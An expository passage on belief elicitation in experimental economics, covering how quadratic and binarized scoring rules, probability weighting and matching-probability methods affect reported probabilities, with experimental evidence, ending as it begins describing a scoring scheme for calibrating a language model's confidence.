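A reporter that believes 90% states about 71%, and one that believes anything from about 35% to 65% states 50%. A reader who sees 50% cannot tell which belief in that range the reporter holds.

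The pooling comes from a kink in the value of the report at 50%, where the better outcome changes sides. If the reporter's belief is 60%, the event's happening has a weight of 0.47 just above 50%, where it is the better outcome, and 0.63 just below 50%, where it is the worse one. Raising the report from 50% reduces its value at a rate of 0.05 per unit, and lowering it does so at a rate of 0.26, so the value peaks sharply at 50%. An honest report of 60% would score 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, which this reporter values at 0.735, less than the certain 0.75 from reporting 50%.

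A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with smooth utility has no such kink. When it moves its report slightly away from 50%, the average gain is proportional to the move, but the disutility of the added risk is proportional to the square of the move. The gain is larger for a small enough move, so it never reports exactly 50% unless that is its belief. For a rank-dependent reporter, the disutility of the added risk is proportional to the move, which economists call first-order risk aversion.

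Smaller payments therefore do not help, just as they do not help with ambiguity aversion. A rank-dependent reporter with linear utility and γ = 0.61 who believes an event is 70% likely reports 53%, whether the quadratic rule pays up to $10 or up to one cent.

An ambiguity-averse reporter would also state the values in the table's last column if it considered every probability from w(p) to 1 − w(1 − p) and judged each report by the worst of them. *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) lists such worst-case reasoning among the many theories that share the rank-dependent formula when there are only two outcomes. A report on an event of unknown probability therefore cannot show whether the reporter has a range of beliefs or weights a single belief unevenly, but reports on dice or coins can, because their probabilities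 are known.

The width of the flat stretch depends on the weighting function. Kothiyal and colleagues plot the reports for square-root utility and a different weighting function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65). In their example, only beliefs from 43% to 57% lead to a report of 50%.

### How often people report one half

Kothiyal and colleagues note that in many experiments a large share of reports are exactly 50%, and find it implausible that so many people believe exactly that. The evidence is clearer when the true probabilities are known. At the University of Amsterdam, 45 participants stated the chance that a random number would fall in a given range, under a quadratic rule that paid between €3 and €15. They could work out the exact answer, which was 50% in one round out of 20. Yet 39.8% of their reports were 50%, rising to 62.2% when the true chance was 45% or 55%. In another experiment, with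 93 participants, 15.3% of reports were 50%, though only 5% should have been.

Doubt about the right answer cannot easily explain these reports, because the participants had the information to calculate it. Uneven weighting can explain many of them. With γ = 0.61, the flat stretch covers about 29% of the probability scale. But everyone with this function would report 50% when the true chance was 45% or 55%, and more than a third of the Amsterdam reports were not 50%. People probably differ in how they weight probabilities, and some may weight them evenly.

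Two smaller experiments found little distortion. *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) describes an experiment in which 21 people judged from a series of tosses whether a coin was fair or tended to repeat its last result. The same people then chose among gambles with known chances and the same payments as the scoring rule. From these choices, the researchers worked out what each person would report for any belief, and used this to correct the earlier reports. After they excluded three people with inconsistent choices, the corrected and original reports differed by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with no systematic bias.

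In the undergraduate thesis *Finding True Beliefs*, Thammaiah (2011) ran a similar test online with bonuses of up to $1. The reports showed no overall bias, and correcting them for each person's estimated utility and weighting functions made them less accurate. Thammaiah suggests that people may maximise expected value when gains are small, or that participants may have misunderstood the payments or found them too small to think about.

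The stakes were also low in Sonnemans and Offerman's experiment, where a single report could earn at most about 56 US cents. But rank-dependent utility with a fixed weighting function predicts pooling at any stakes, so the small payments do not explain why these results differ from the theory's prediction. Sonnemans and Offerman's participants also cannot have simply been stating their beliefs out of habit, because the gambles did not ask for a probability. The two experiments had too few participants to rule out uneven weighting in general, but they are a reason not to assume γ = 0.61 for any particular reporter.

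### Recovering beliefs from decision weights

Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that a rank-dependent reporter still misreports when the designer tailors the score using the inverse of the reporter's utility function. The inverse cancels the utility function, so the reporter maximises the sum of the original scores, each multiplied by its decision weight. These weights are positive and add up to one, so the sum has the same form as an expected score. The reporter therefore states its decision weights as if they were its probabilities.

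In Carvalho's example, a reporter that believes an event is 80% likely states 60.7% if all scores are positive. If all scores are negative, it treats them as losses, applies the weighting function with γ = 0.69 to the worse outcome, and states 74.3%. The report can therefore change by almost 14 points depending on whether a designer describes the same accuracy as a reward or a penalty.

To recover the belief in Carvalho's method, the designer first measures the reporter's utility function by some other method and builds the tailored rule from it. The designer then asks for reports on events with known chances, such as tosses of biased coins, under a version of the rule in which the same outcome always earns the higher payment. Each report gives one point on the weighting curve, and chances spaced five percentage points apart trace the curve without any assumption about its formula. The designer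 can then use the curve to convert reports back into beliefs. For a reporter with γ = 0.61, a report of 71% corresponds to a belief of 90%.

As with curved utility, a mistaken correction can make the estimate worse. If the reporter who stated 71% were maximising its expected score, reading the curve backward would introduce an error of 19 percentage points.

The correction also works only if the payments for different outcomes differ. Carvalho's result takes the ranking of the outcomes as given, but under the ordinary quadratic score the ranking depends on the report. Suppose a reporter believes an event is 60% likely. When the event pays more than its absence, the reporter gives the event a weight of 47% and its absence 53%. But if it reported 47%, the event would pay less than its absence, and those weights would no longer apply. Its best report is 50%, and no curve can recover the belief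 from that report.

The same problem occurs with more outcomes. Thammaiah extends the recovery of beliefs under the quadratic rule to any number of outcomes, and proves that a reporter whose utility is not convex ranks the outcomes in its report as it does in its beliefs. Suppose its beliefs are 50%, 30% and 20%, its utility is linear, and γ = 0.61. The decision weights for that ranking are 42%, 19% and 39%. The reporter cannot state these without reversing the order of the last two outcomes, so its best report is 42%, 29% and 29%. It would make the same report if its beliefs were 50%, 25% and 25%.

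### Fixing the ranking

Kothiyal and colleagues prevent pooling by making the same outcome score higher whatever the report. They add one point to the quadratic score when the event happens, so the score is 2 − (1 − r)² if it happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. The extra point does not depend on the report, so the rule is still proper for a reporter that maximises its expected score. The reporter now never scores lower if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the event's weight is w(p) for every report. Economists call gambles that rank the outcomes in the same order comonotonic.

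With linear utility, the best report under this rule is w(p) for every belief p. Reporters with γ = 0.61 that believe 40%, 50% and 60% would report 37%, 42% and 47%. Under the ordinary rule, all three would report 50%. The reports still differ from the beliefs, but each report corresponds to only one belief.

An earlier method, in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), also corrected quadratic scores for uneven weighting, but it could not separate the beliefs pooled at 50%. Another gap was that, under the ordinary rule, a designer can infer an event's weight as the better outcome from a report only if the reporter thinks the event is more likely than not. When an event's probability is unknown, that weight may have no simple relation to the weight of the event not happening. A designer can measure both weights by adding the point first when the event happens and then when it does not.

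If utility is curved, the report also depends on how much the reporter values extra money at each payment. Kothiyal and colleagues avoid having to measure this:

1. Ask for a report on the event of interest under the modified rule.
2. Use the same rule for events with known chances, and find one that leads to the same report.
3. Take that known chance as the reporter's belief.

The method works because the same report brings the same payments for both events, so curved utility affects both reports equally. The two events must then have the same decision weight, and the same probability if the reporter weights all events by the same function. The designer doesn't need to know the utility or weighting function, but does need each person's reports on enough events with known probabilities to find a match.

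If the reporter treats unknown chances differently from known ones, the matched chance reflects both its belief and its attitude to ambiguity. Kothiyal and colleagues leave open how to separate the two, and note that decision theorists disagree about whether ambiguity changes people's beliefs or only their choices.

Their approach also requires a bounded score. A log score falls to minus infinity as the probability reported for the outcome that occurred approaches zero, so no fixed bonus can keep the ranking the same for every report. Noise in the reports makes the method least precise where the reporting curve is shallow. With γ = 0.61 and linear utility, reports rise by only about 10 points as beliefs rise from 40% to 60%, so a two-point error in a report there becomes an error of about four points in the inferred belief.

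### Other theories without independence

Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, published in 1991, also drops the independence axiom. An outcome is disappointing if it is worse than the sure amount that the person finds as good as the whole gamble, and the theory multiplies the weight of such outcomes by 1 + β. With two outcomes, the worse one is always the disappointing one, so the better one has weight

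p / (1 + β(1 − p)).

Under the quadratic score with linear utility, this reporter also has a kink at 50%. If β = 1, it reports 50% for every belief from one third to two thirds. Outside that range, it halves the odds of the outcome it considers more likely, so it reports a belief of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) as 82%.

Some of the pooling in experiments may therefore come from a dislike of disappointment or loss. When the Amsterdam researchers gave other participants a quadratic rule with smaller penalties for payments below the amount guaranteed by a 50% report, the share of 50% reports fell from 39.8% to 10.1%. They designed this rule to offset loss aversion, but it would also reduce pooling by people who weight probabilities unevenly, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

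Carvalho gives another example, a model by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. It raises each probability to a power, gives the worse of two outcomes double weight, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. With a power of 0.7, a reporter that believes 80% reports 56.9% under a tailored rule with positive scores. A designer who wrongly assumed the Tversky–Kahneman function with γ = 0.61 would infer from this report a belief of 75%. Kothiyal and colleagues' matching procedure avoids this error because it compares two reports by the same person and does not rely on a formula for the weights.

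Their modified rule can also help tell the theories apart. Suppose an event has a known chance of 10%, the reporter's utility is linear, and the rule adds a point if the event happens. A reporter that maximises its expected score states 10%. One with the Tversky–Kahneman weighting function and γ = 0.61 states 19%, because it overweights small chances of the better outcome. A disappointment-averse reporter with β = 1 states 5%.

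## Paying the reporter in lottery tickets

Curved utility distorts a report because the reporter compares different amounts of money. A designer can avoid this by offering a single prize and letting the report determine the chance of winning it. Leonard Savage suggested paying in probabilities in 1971, and Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, traces the idea back through Cedric Smith in 1961 to Savage's own work in 1954. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf paid people in lottery tickets in bargaining experiments in 1979, hoping to make them act as if they were risk-neutral. Franklin Allen applied the idea to reports of an event's probability in 1987.

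Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, generalized the method and gave it the name economists now use. The method quickly became a standard tool after they published the paper as *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). It solves the problems of both risk aversion and uneven weighting, but it gives the reporter a two-stage gamble and works only if the reporter combines the stages into a single chance of winning.

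### The binarized scoring rule

With the quadratic score and a prize of $8, the procedure is as follows:

1. The reporter states a probability r.
2. The event happens or does not, and the experimenter works out the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if it happened and r² if it did not.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The reporter wins the $8 if the squared error is smaller than that number, and otherwise gets nothing.

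A squared error of 0.04 is below the drawn number 96% of the time, so the reporter's chance of winning is simply its quadratic score. Its overall chance of winning is therefore its expected quadratic score, which is highest when r equals its real probability p. For an event that is 80% likely, the chances are:

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
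|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Other measures of error work the same way. If the experimenter asks for an estimate of some quantity, the best answer is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. The error needs an upper limit because the chance of winning cannot fall below zero. Healy notes that this rules out the log score.

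### Why uneven weighting does no harm

With only two possible results, the shape of the utility function no longer matters. If P is the overall chance of winning, an expected-utility maximiser values the gamble at

u(0) + P · [u(8) − u(0)],

which rises with P for anyone who prefers $8 to nothing. A rank-dependent reporter replaces P with w(P). Since w also rises with P, the same report is best.

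Under the ordinary quadratic score, a rank-dependent reporter with γ = 0.61 that believed an event was 70% likely would report 53%. Under the binarized rule, an honest report gives it a 79% chance of the prize, and a report of 50% gives it a 75% chance. It weights these chances as 0.60 and 0.57, so it prefers the honest report. Its preferences still violate independence, but the violation no longer affects the report.

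Hossain and Okui prove a more general result for Mark Machina's 1982 theory, which drops the independence axiom. This result requires only that the reporter prefer a higher chance of the better prize to a lower one. Their proof for the original 1979 version of prospect theory also requires that losing bring no positive utility. In that version, the weights on winning and losing need not add up to one, so a reporter who received a consolation prize for losing might prefer a smaller chance of the main prize.

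Paying in lottery tickets doesn't help with a reporter that has a range of probabilities and judges each report by the one that gives the worst result. For any report, the lowest chance of winning equals the lowest expected quadratic score, so a reporter with a range of 60% to 80% still reports 60%.

### A reporter who does not combine the stages

All of these results assume the reduction axiom, which says that the reporter combines its two tickets, one for each outcome, into a single overall chance of winning. Dustan, Koutout and Leo (2021), in *Belief Elicitation without Reduction*, point out that Hossain and Okui rely on this axiom without stating it. Healy proves that the axiom is necessary for honest reporting to be optimal under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule.

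Suppose instead that the reporter takes the stages one at a time. It gives a ticket with winning chance x the value √x, and then averages these values over whether the event happens. If x₁ is the chance of winning when the event happens and x₀ the chance when it does not, it maximises

p√x₁ + (1 − p)√x₀, where x₁ = 1 − (1 − r)² and x₀ = 1 − r².

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

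believed odds = reported odds × √(x₁/x₀).

For a belief of 80%, the believed odds are 4 to 1. A report of 73.7% has odds of 2.8 to 1, with winning chances of 93% and 46%. The square root of their ratio is 1.43, and 2.8 × 1.43 = 4, so this is the best report. The distortion is similar at other beliefs:

| Belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 60% | 57.5% |
| 70% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 73.7% |
| 90% | 83.4% |
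| 99% | 96.4% |

The curve √x has the same effect here as a risk-averse utility function has on money. To the reporter, an increase from 36% to 51% on the less likely ticket feels large, and a fall from 96% to 91% on the more likely one feels small. But changing the prize makes no difference, because its value multiplies both terms, and neither does halving every winning chance. It helps to guarantee the reporter a 50% chance and let the score determine only the other half, because the two tickets are then more alike in proportion. The reporter that believes 80% would then state about 77%. This also halves the amount by which misreporting lowers the reporter's chance of winning.

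The square-root reporter violates both axioms, but it would still report honestly if it violated only one. If it combined the stages, it would maximise the square root of the overall chance of winning, which is highest at the honest report. If it took the stages one at a time but valued a ticket in proportion to its chance of winning, it would in effect maximise the overall chance, which is also highest at the honest report.

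Failing to combine the stages can move reports toward or away from 50%, depending on how the reporter values known chances. Consider the rank-dependent reporter with linear utility and γ = 0.61. Suppose it replaces each ticket with the sum of money it finds equally good, then weights these sums by rank as it would any other gamble. If it believes an event is 55% likely, it reports 50%. If it believes the event is 60% likely, it reports about 82%, because its weighting curve is steep near certainty and that report gives it a 97% chance of winning if the event happens.

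### The Pittsburgh experiment

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. They argue that a method should be incentive compatible in people's behaviour as well as in a proof, and propose two minimum conditions. First, telling people about the incentives should make them report more honestly. Second, when people choose directly among the payments on offer, most should pick the one that is best according to the theory.

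The participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten periods, a computer chose between a red urn and a blue urn, and the screen displayed the chance that it would choose red: 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Participants first reported how likely red was, so they only had to repeat the number on the screen. They then saw two balls from the chosen urn, one at a time, and reported again after each. Everyone was told in the instructions that the most accurate guess gave the largest chance of winning the $8 prize.

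Five groups of about 60 people differed only in what else they learned about the incentives:

- **Information:** The screen displayed both chances of winning for any report they considered, and participants saw the chance they had earned after each period.
- **Calculator:** Participants had the same information and a tool that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report.
- **No information:** Participants received no numbers apart from the size of the prize.
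- **Feedback:** Participants started with no numbers, but after each period they saw the chance of winning they had earned.
- **Description:** Participants read how random draws would decide the prize, but saw no winning chances.

The table gives the share of first reports that differed from the known chance. The last three columns leave out the periods when that chance was 50%.

| Group | False reports, all periods | False reports, chance not 50% | Moved toward 50% | Moved toward the nearer extreme |
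|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two periods | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two periods | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

The remaining false reports fell on the wrong side of 50%. In the information group, 85% of participants misreported at least once, compared with half of the no-information group. The average false report in the information group was 17 points from the known chance. When the known chance was not 50%, 41% of that group's reports were more than five points off.

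Danz and colleagues also estimate how far the reports moved on average. When the known chance was 20% or 80%, reports moved 29% of the way to 50%, which would turn 80% into about 71%. At 30% and 70% they moved 15% of the way, which would turn 70% into 67%. The square-root reporter would shift by similar amounts, stating 74% instead of 80% and 65% instead of 70%. But the averages combine many people who were honest with others who misreported by a wide margin.

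Misreporting cost participants very little. When the known chance was 80%, reporting 70% lowered the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents. Since each report had a one in fifteen chance of counting for payment, the expected cost was about half a cent. Low costs can't be the whole explanation, because the no-information group faced the same costs and was more honest. But with costs this low, even a weak preference for making the two tickets' chances of winning more equal could have a large effect. One participant wrote that they started at 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the $8 anyway.

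Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the misreporting. Participants' choices between gambles and sure amounts did not predict how often they misreported or whether their reports moved toward 50%.

The feedback group's results are harder to interpret. Its participants made more false reports as they saw what they had earned, which supports the claim that learning about the incentives reduces honesty. But in the last two periods, more than three times as many of the group's reports moved toward the nearer extreme as toward 50%. This differs from the pattern in the information group and does not look like a growing wish to even out the tickets. These figures are imprecise because they come from only two periods.

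In a separate experiment that did not ask about beliefs, Danz and colleagues offered 162 participants a choice of eleven pairs of tickets, with the same chances of winning as under the binarized rule. They told participants that the red ticket would count with a chance of 20% or 30%. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the chance was 20%, about half chose a pair with more equal chances than the best one, and a fifth chose a more extreme pair. Confusion about how to state a belief cannot explain these choices. But participants had no hint about which pair was best, whereas the instructions in the main experiment told everyone that accurate reports would be rewarded.

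### The calculator and the role of reduction

Danz and colleagues use the false-report rates to estimate how much each cause contributes. When the known chance was not 50%, 20.3% of reports were false even without numbers, compared with 52.8% in the information group. They therefore attribute 38% of the information group's false reports to the task itself. The calculator lowered the rate to 39.8%, so they attribute about 25% to a failure to reduce the two-stage gamble. They attribute the other 37% to some other feature of the incentives.

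The calculator's effect is good evidence that arithmetic was part of the problem. It cut the share of reports moving toward 50% from 28.3% to 16.9%, but left the share moving toward the nearer extreme almost unchanged. Mistakes in combining the tickets seem to account for much of the movement toward 50%. The overall fall of 13 points is borderline significant (p = 0.056), so the 25% figure is rough.

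It is also a poor measure of how many people violate the reduction axiom. Someone may misjudge the overall chance, which a calculator can correct. Someone else may know that tickets of 96% and 36% give an overall chance of 84% and still prefer tickets of 91% and 51%. The square-root reporter has this kind of preference and makes no arithmetic error, so a calculator would not change its report. The decomposition would count its false reports toward the 37% caused by "other" features, although it violates reduction as clearly as someone who miscalculates the overall chance.

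Two further problems affect the estimate in opposite directions. Participants in the calculator group had to enter their belief and interpret the result, and those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking misreported less. This was not true in the information or no-information groups, so the calculator may have failed to help some people who could not combine the stages. But the calculator also showed the highest number for the honest report, and people may have reported honestly because of that display, without changing how they valued the tickets.

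A more direct test would measure whether each person values a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent equally, and compare this with their reports. In 2021, Dustan and colleagues registered such an experiment, with 600 planned participants. It would compare the binarized rule with a method that does not require reduction, and check whether people who violate the axiom account for any difference.

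### Lottery tickets against money

Other experiments are more favourable to the binarized rule, mainly because they compare it with the ordinary quadratic rule. Hossain and Okui asked 153 students at Hokkaido University for the chance of drawing a ball of a given colour from an urn whose contents they knew. Each student made one paid report under each rule. After the researchers dropped 30 missing or abnormal reports, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic one. Their regression estimates that when the true chance was 10%, students reported an average of 12% under the binarized rule and 17% under the quadratic. More risk-averse students shifted their reports further toward 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one, as the theory predicts. But the binarized reports still differed from the true chances by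 more than random error would explain.

Those students saw both rules together, which may have revealed the purpose of the experiment. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) avoided this by comparing 60 people who started with the binarized rule and 60 who started with the quadratic, and it kept every report. When the true chance was not 50%, risk-averse participants were off by 9 points on average under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic. The difference was not significant for other participants.

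These results are compatible with those from Pittsburgh, because paying in tickets can remove the distortion caused by risk aversion and still leave one caused by the two-stage gamble. Danz and colleagues also ran their information test on the quadratic rule, with new participants online. When the known chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false with information about the incentives and 25.6% without it. The quadratic rule therefore fails the test too, although it is unwise to compare the rates for the two rules because the earlier sessions were in a laboratory.

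Experiments on lottery payment in general disagree more sharply. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995, published 1999) paid one group in money and another in lottery tickets to choose between gambles and value them. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality, and the gap widened when participants had easy access to each option's expected value and a measure of its spread. That information should have helped if people were only failing to do the arithmetic. In *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) used two common tests of risk attitudes and found that, depending on the test, fewer than half of participants behaved as if risk neutral when paid in tickets. But *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* reports that tickets moved people significantly toward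 risk neutrality in a simpler experiment.

The one formal check of the Pittsburgh results, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025), reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias toward 50%. This shows that the finding holds under other analyses of the same data, but not that it would recur with other people. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to collect new data from 140 people at a conference, using the UK National Lottery as the source of known chances, but got only eight participants.

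### What the distortion does to research

Of 31 papers that Danz and colleagues list as using the binarized rule, 70% gave participants at least some numbers about the incentives. To see whether showing such numbers could change a study's conclusions, Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Participants in groups of four added numbers, then stated how likely they were to have come first, second, third or fourth. Among those who weren't shown their chances of winning the prize, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. Among those who were shown them, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. Without this information, men's answers were further from an even spread across the four ranks, so they had more room to move toward it.

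The simplest repair is to withhold the numbers. The description group did almost as well as the no-information group, so experimenters can at least explain how the draw works. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this, because an incentive should still work when people understand it. Withholding the numbers would also fail with a reporter who can work out the chances from the description. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule was mentally more demanding than asking people for their beliefs, so it is unclear whether the incentives are worth the extra effort. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

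Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less information. A researcher who needs to know only which outcome a person thinks most likely can ask for that outcome and pay a prize if it occurs. A researcher who needs to know only whether a belief exceeds 30% can ask just that. When there are fewer possible answers, a wrong one can lower the person's chance of winning by much more than one percentage point.

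## Matching an event to a known chance

The binarized rule requires the reporter to combine two lottery tickets. Another method also rewards the reporter with a chance of a prize but avoids this step. It finds what economists call the matching probability, which is the known chance of winning the prize that the reporter considers exactly as good as winning it if the event happens.

The method adapts one that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 for finding out how much a good is worth to someone. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, credits David Grether with first applying it to beliefs in 1981. Edi Karni analysed it formally in 2009. With a prize of $8, it works as follows:

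1. The reporter states a probability r.
2. A computer draws a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If x is at most r, the reporter wins the $8 if the event happens.
4. If x is above r, the reporter gets a lottery ticket that wins the $8 with chance x.

Healy explains the method to participants as a list of 100 questions. Each question asks whether they would rather win a prize if the event happens or have a known chance of winning the same prize. That chance rises from 1% in the first question to 100% in the last. Participants say where they would switch from the event to the known chance. The experimenter then picks one question at random and gives them the option that their switch point implies for that question.

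### Why honesty is best at every draw

Suppose a reporter believes an event is 70% likely and considers reporting 80%. There are three cases:

- If x is 70% or less, both reports give it the bet on the event.
- If x is between 70% and 80%, the honest report gives it a ticket with a better than 70% chance, but a report of 80% leaves it with the bet on the event.
- If x is above 80%, both reports give it the same ticket.

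Reporting 60% makes a difference only if x is between 60% and 70%. The reporter then gets a ticket with less than a 70% chance of winning, instead of the bet on the event, which it believes has a 70% chance. The honest report is therefore at least as good as any other for every x, and better for some.

Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, lists what this argument assumes. The reporter must value a bet on the event exactly as much as a ticket that wins the prize with some known chance p, must always prefer a higher chance of the prize, and must have no other stake in the event. It must also avoid choosing a report if another would give it something better at some draws and nothing worse at any. It does not need to be risk-neutral or satisfy the independence axiom over the whole two-stage gamble.

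The earlier reporter, which values a ticket with chance x at √x and then averages these values, reports 73.7% under the binarized rule when it believes 80%. With matching, the computer draws first and leaves only one ticket, so the reporter compares √0.8 with √x, switches at x = 80%, and reports honestly.

The experimenter has to offer the known chance as a real lottery ticket. If the experimenter instead paid the ticket's expected value, x × $8, in cash, a reporter who believed the event was 80% likely and whose utility was the square root of money would report 64%, because $5.12 in cash would be worth as much to them as an 80% chance of $8. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) shows that a similar method for eliciting quantiles (the values below which a quantity falls with a given probability) also needs this second random draw to remove the effect of risk aversion.

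### The average is a quadratic score

The computer draws a number no higher than r with chance r, and the reporter then wins with chance p. Draws above r add the integral of x from r to 1, which is (1 − r²)/2. The overall chance of winning is therefore

rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

The report appears only in the last term, half the squared gap between report and belief. For an event that is 80% likely, the chances are:

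| Report | Matching, if the event happens | Matching, if it does not | Matching, overall | Binarized rule, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 9.5% | 81.5% | 83% |
| 80% | 98% | 18% | 82% | 84% |
| 70% | 95.5% | 25.5% | 81.5% | 83% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

A misreport lowers the overall chance of winning by half as much as it does under the binarized rule. Apart from that, the overall chances under the two methods differ only by an amount that does not depend on the report. A learner trained on the average result therefore has the same objective under both methods, as long as it cannot change the event's probability. The methods differ only for a reporter that responds to the individual choices.

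The draws can also be non-uniform. If the computer draws values near r with density f(r), then raising a report of r changes the overall chance of winning at the rate f(r)(p − r), so an honest report is best for any density that is positive everywhere. Each row of the list is one of the yes/no decisions in Schervish's account of proper scores, and the density is the weight on that decision.

### When the reporter considers all the draws together

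A reporter might first work out its chance of winning if the event happens and its chance if it does not, which are the first two columns of chances in the table. These are again two tickets to combine. The square-root reporter then reports 68% when it believes 80%, and 41% when it believes 50%. It understates its belief because the safe report is now 0%, which gives a 50% chance of winning whether or not the event happens.

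A reporter that combines everything into one overall chance of winning is still honest under matching. Healy shows that the reduction the binarized rule needs also guarantees honesty under matching, but honesty under matching does not guarantee that reduction. In theory, matching therefore works for every reporter for which all scaled versions of the binarized quadratic rule work, and for some others.

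People sometimes seem to treat a list as a single choice. Healy describes an experiment he ran with Alexander Brown in which participants did not choose truthfully when all the rows of a list appeared on one screen, but did when each row had its own screen and the order was random. The answers on the single screen were still unbiased for the row that the experimenters paid. Asking 100 separate questions takes too long in practice, so Healy recommends in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* putting the list in a scroll box or leaving it off the decision screen.

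Ambiguity aversion causes a different problem. A reporter may put an event's probability between 40% and 60% and judge each bet by the worst probability in that range. It then reports 40% for the event happening and 40% for it not happening. These are its matching probabilities but not its beliefs. They add up to 80%, so asking both questions can reveal the ambiguity.

But if the experimenter asks both questions and pays for one at random, the reporter can hedge. Whatever the event's probability, two reports of 40% give it a 62% chance of winning overall, and two reports of 50% give it 62.5%. A reporter that considers the questions together therefore prefers to report 50% twice, and looks as if it firmly believes 50%. Healy warns against relying on such methods if people are ambiguity averse and treat a random draw before the event as equivalent to one after it.

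### How people respond to it

Banko-Ferran and colleagues compared matching, the binarized rule and unpaid questions online, using beliefs that the experimenters had induced. Matching and the binarized rule both took participants more time and effort than the unpaid questions. The binarized rule also led to systematically larger errors than the unpaid questions, while matching reduced accuracy by less.

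Participants who reasoned better about probability made smaller errors under matching, but not under the binarized rule. 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* adds that people who found matching difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule. This fits the theory, since understanding matching lets people see that honesty is best, while those who understand the binarized rule may still dislike its unequal tickets.

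Sun tested whether explaining the incentives of the matching method makes people more honest, as Danz and colleagues did for the binarized rule. The 99 online participants reported the chance of picking a red urn from ten urns. The chances were known and ranged from 10% to 90%, and the bonus was $0.50 per question. All participants were told that honesty was in their interest, but the 50 who were also told exactly how the bonus worked made more false reports than the rest.

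The increase came from people who failed at least one of four questions about the incentives. They were about 23 percentage points more likely to misreport than the group without the explanation, compared with 1 point for those who answered all four correctly. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of confusion, because people who fail such questions may be careless anyway, and the group without the explanation included careless people too. The confused participants' false reports moved toward 50%. Hedging between the event happening and not happening would have moved them toward 0% instead, so misunderstanding is the more likely cause.

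Healy found much less misreporting in an experiment with John Kagel. Students at Ohio State University answered 11 questions alone and in pairs, with 122 students using matching, 122 using the binarized rule and 63 given no details of the incentives. These are the shares who answered three easy questions correctly on their own:

| Question | Matching | Binarized rule | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
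| Chance of red, with 12 red marbles out of 20 | 91.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| An event with a 50% chance | 91.5% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| The median of a distribution | 69.2% | 83.9% | 74.2% |

No method was consistently best. The pairs had to agree on each answer in a chat, which let the researchers look for deliberate misreporting. They found almost none under any method, although ten pairs using the binarized rule, and one using matching, discussed trying out numbers in the calculator.

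These high rates of honesty are only weak evidence that the incentives work, because people may answer such questions honestly without thinking about the payment. The researchers also report preliminary results with the linear score, under which the best report is almost always 0% or 100%. Of more than 30 participants, only one pointed this out in the chat, and their partner dismissed it.

Paying for beliefs may still have other benefits. *Belief elicitation* compared unpaid questions with five paid methods in a two-player game. It found no difference in accuracy, but the paid reports better predicted participants' own actions. The way a method is presented can affect accuracy. In Karni's "clock" version, the known chance rises until either the reporter or a computerised rival drops out. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* found this more accurate than stating a number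 when enough participants were naïve, partly because more participants followed the best strategy when using the clock.

### Training a language model on every threshold

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model's confidence in its own answers. It starts from a scheme by Adam Kalai and colleagues that sets a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" if the model's chance of being right is above t.

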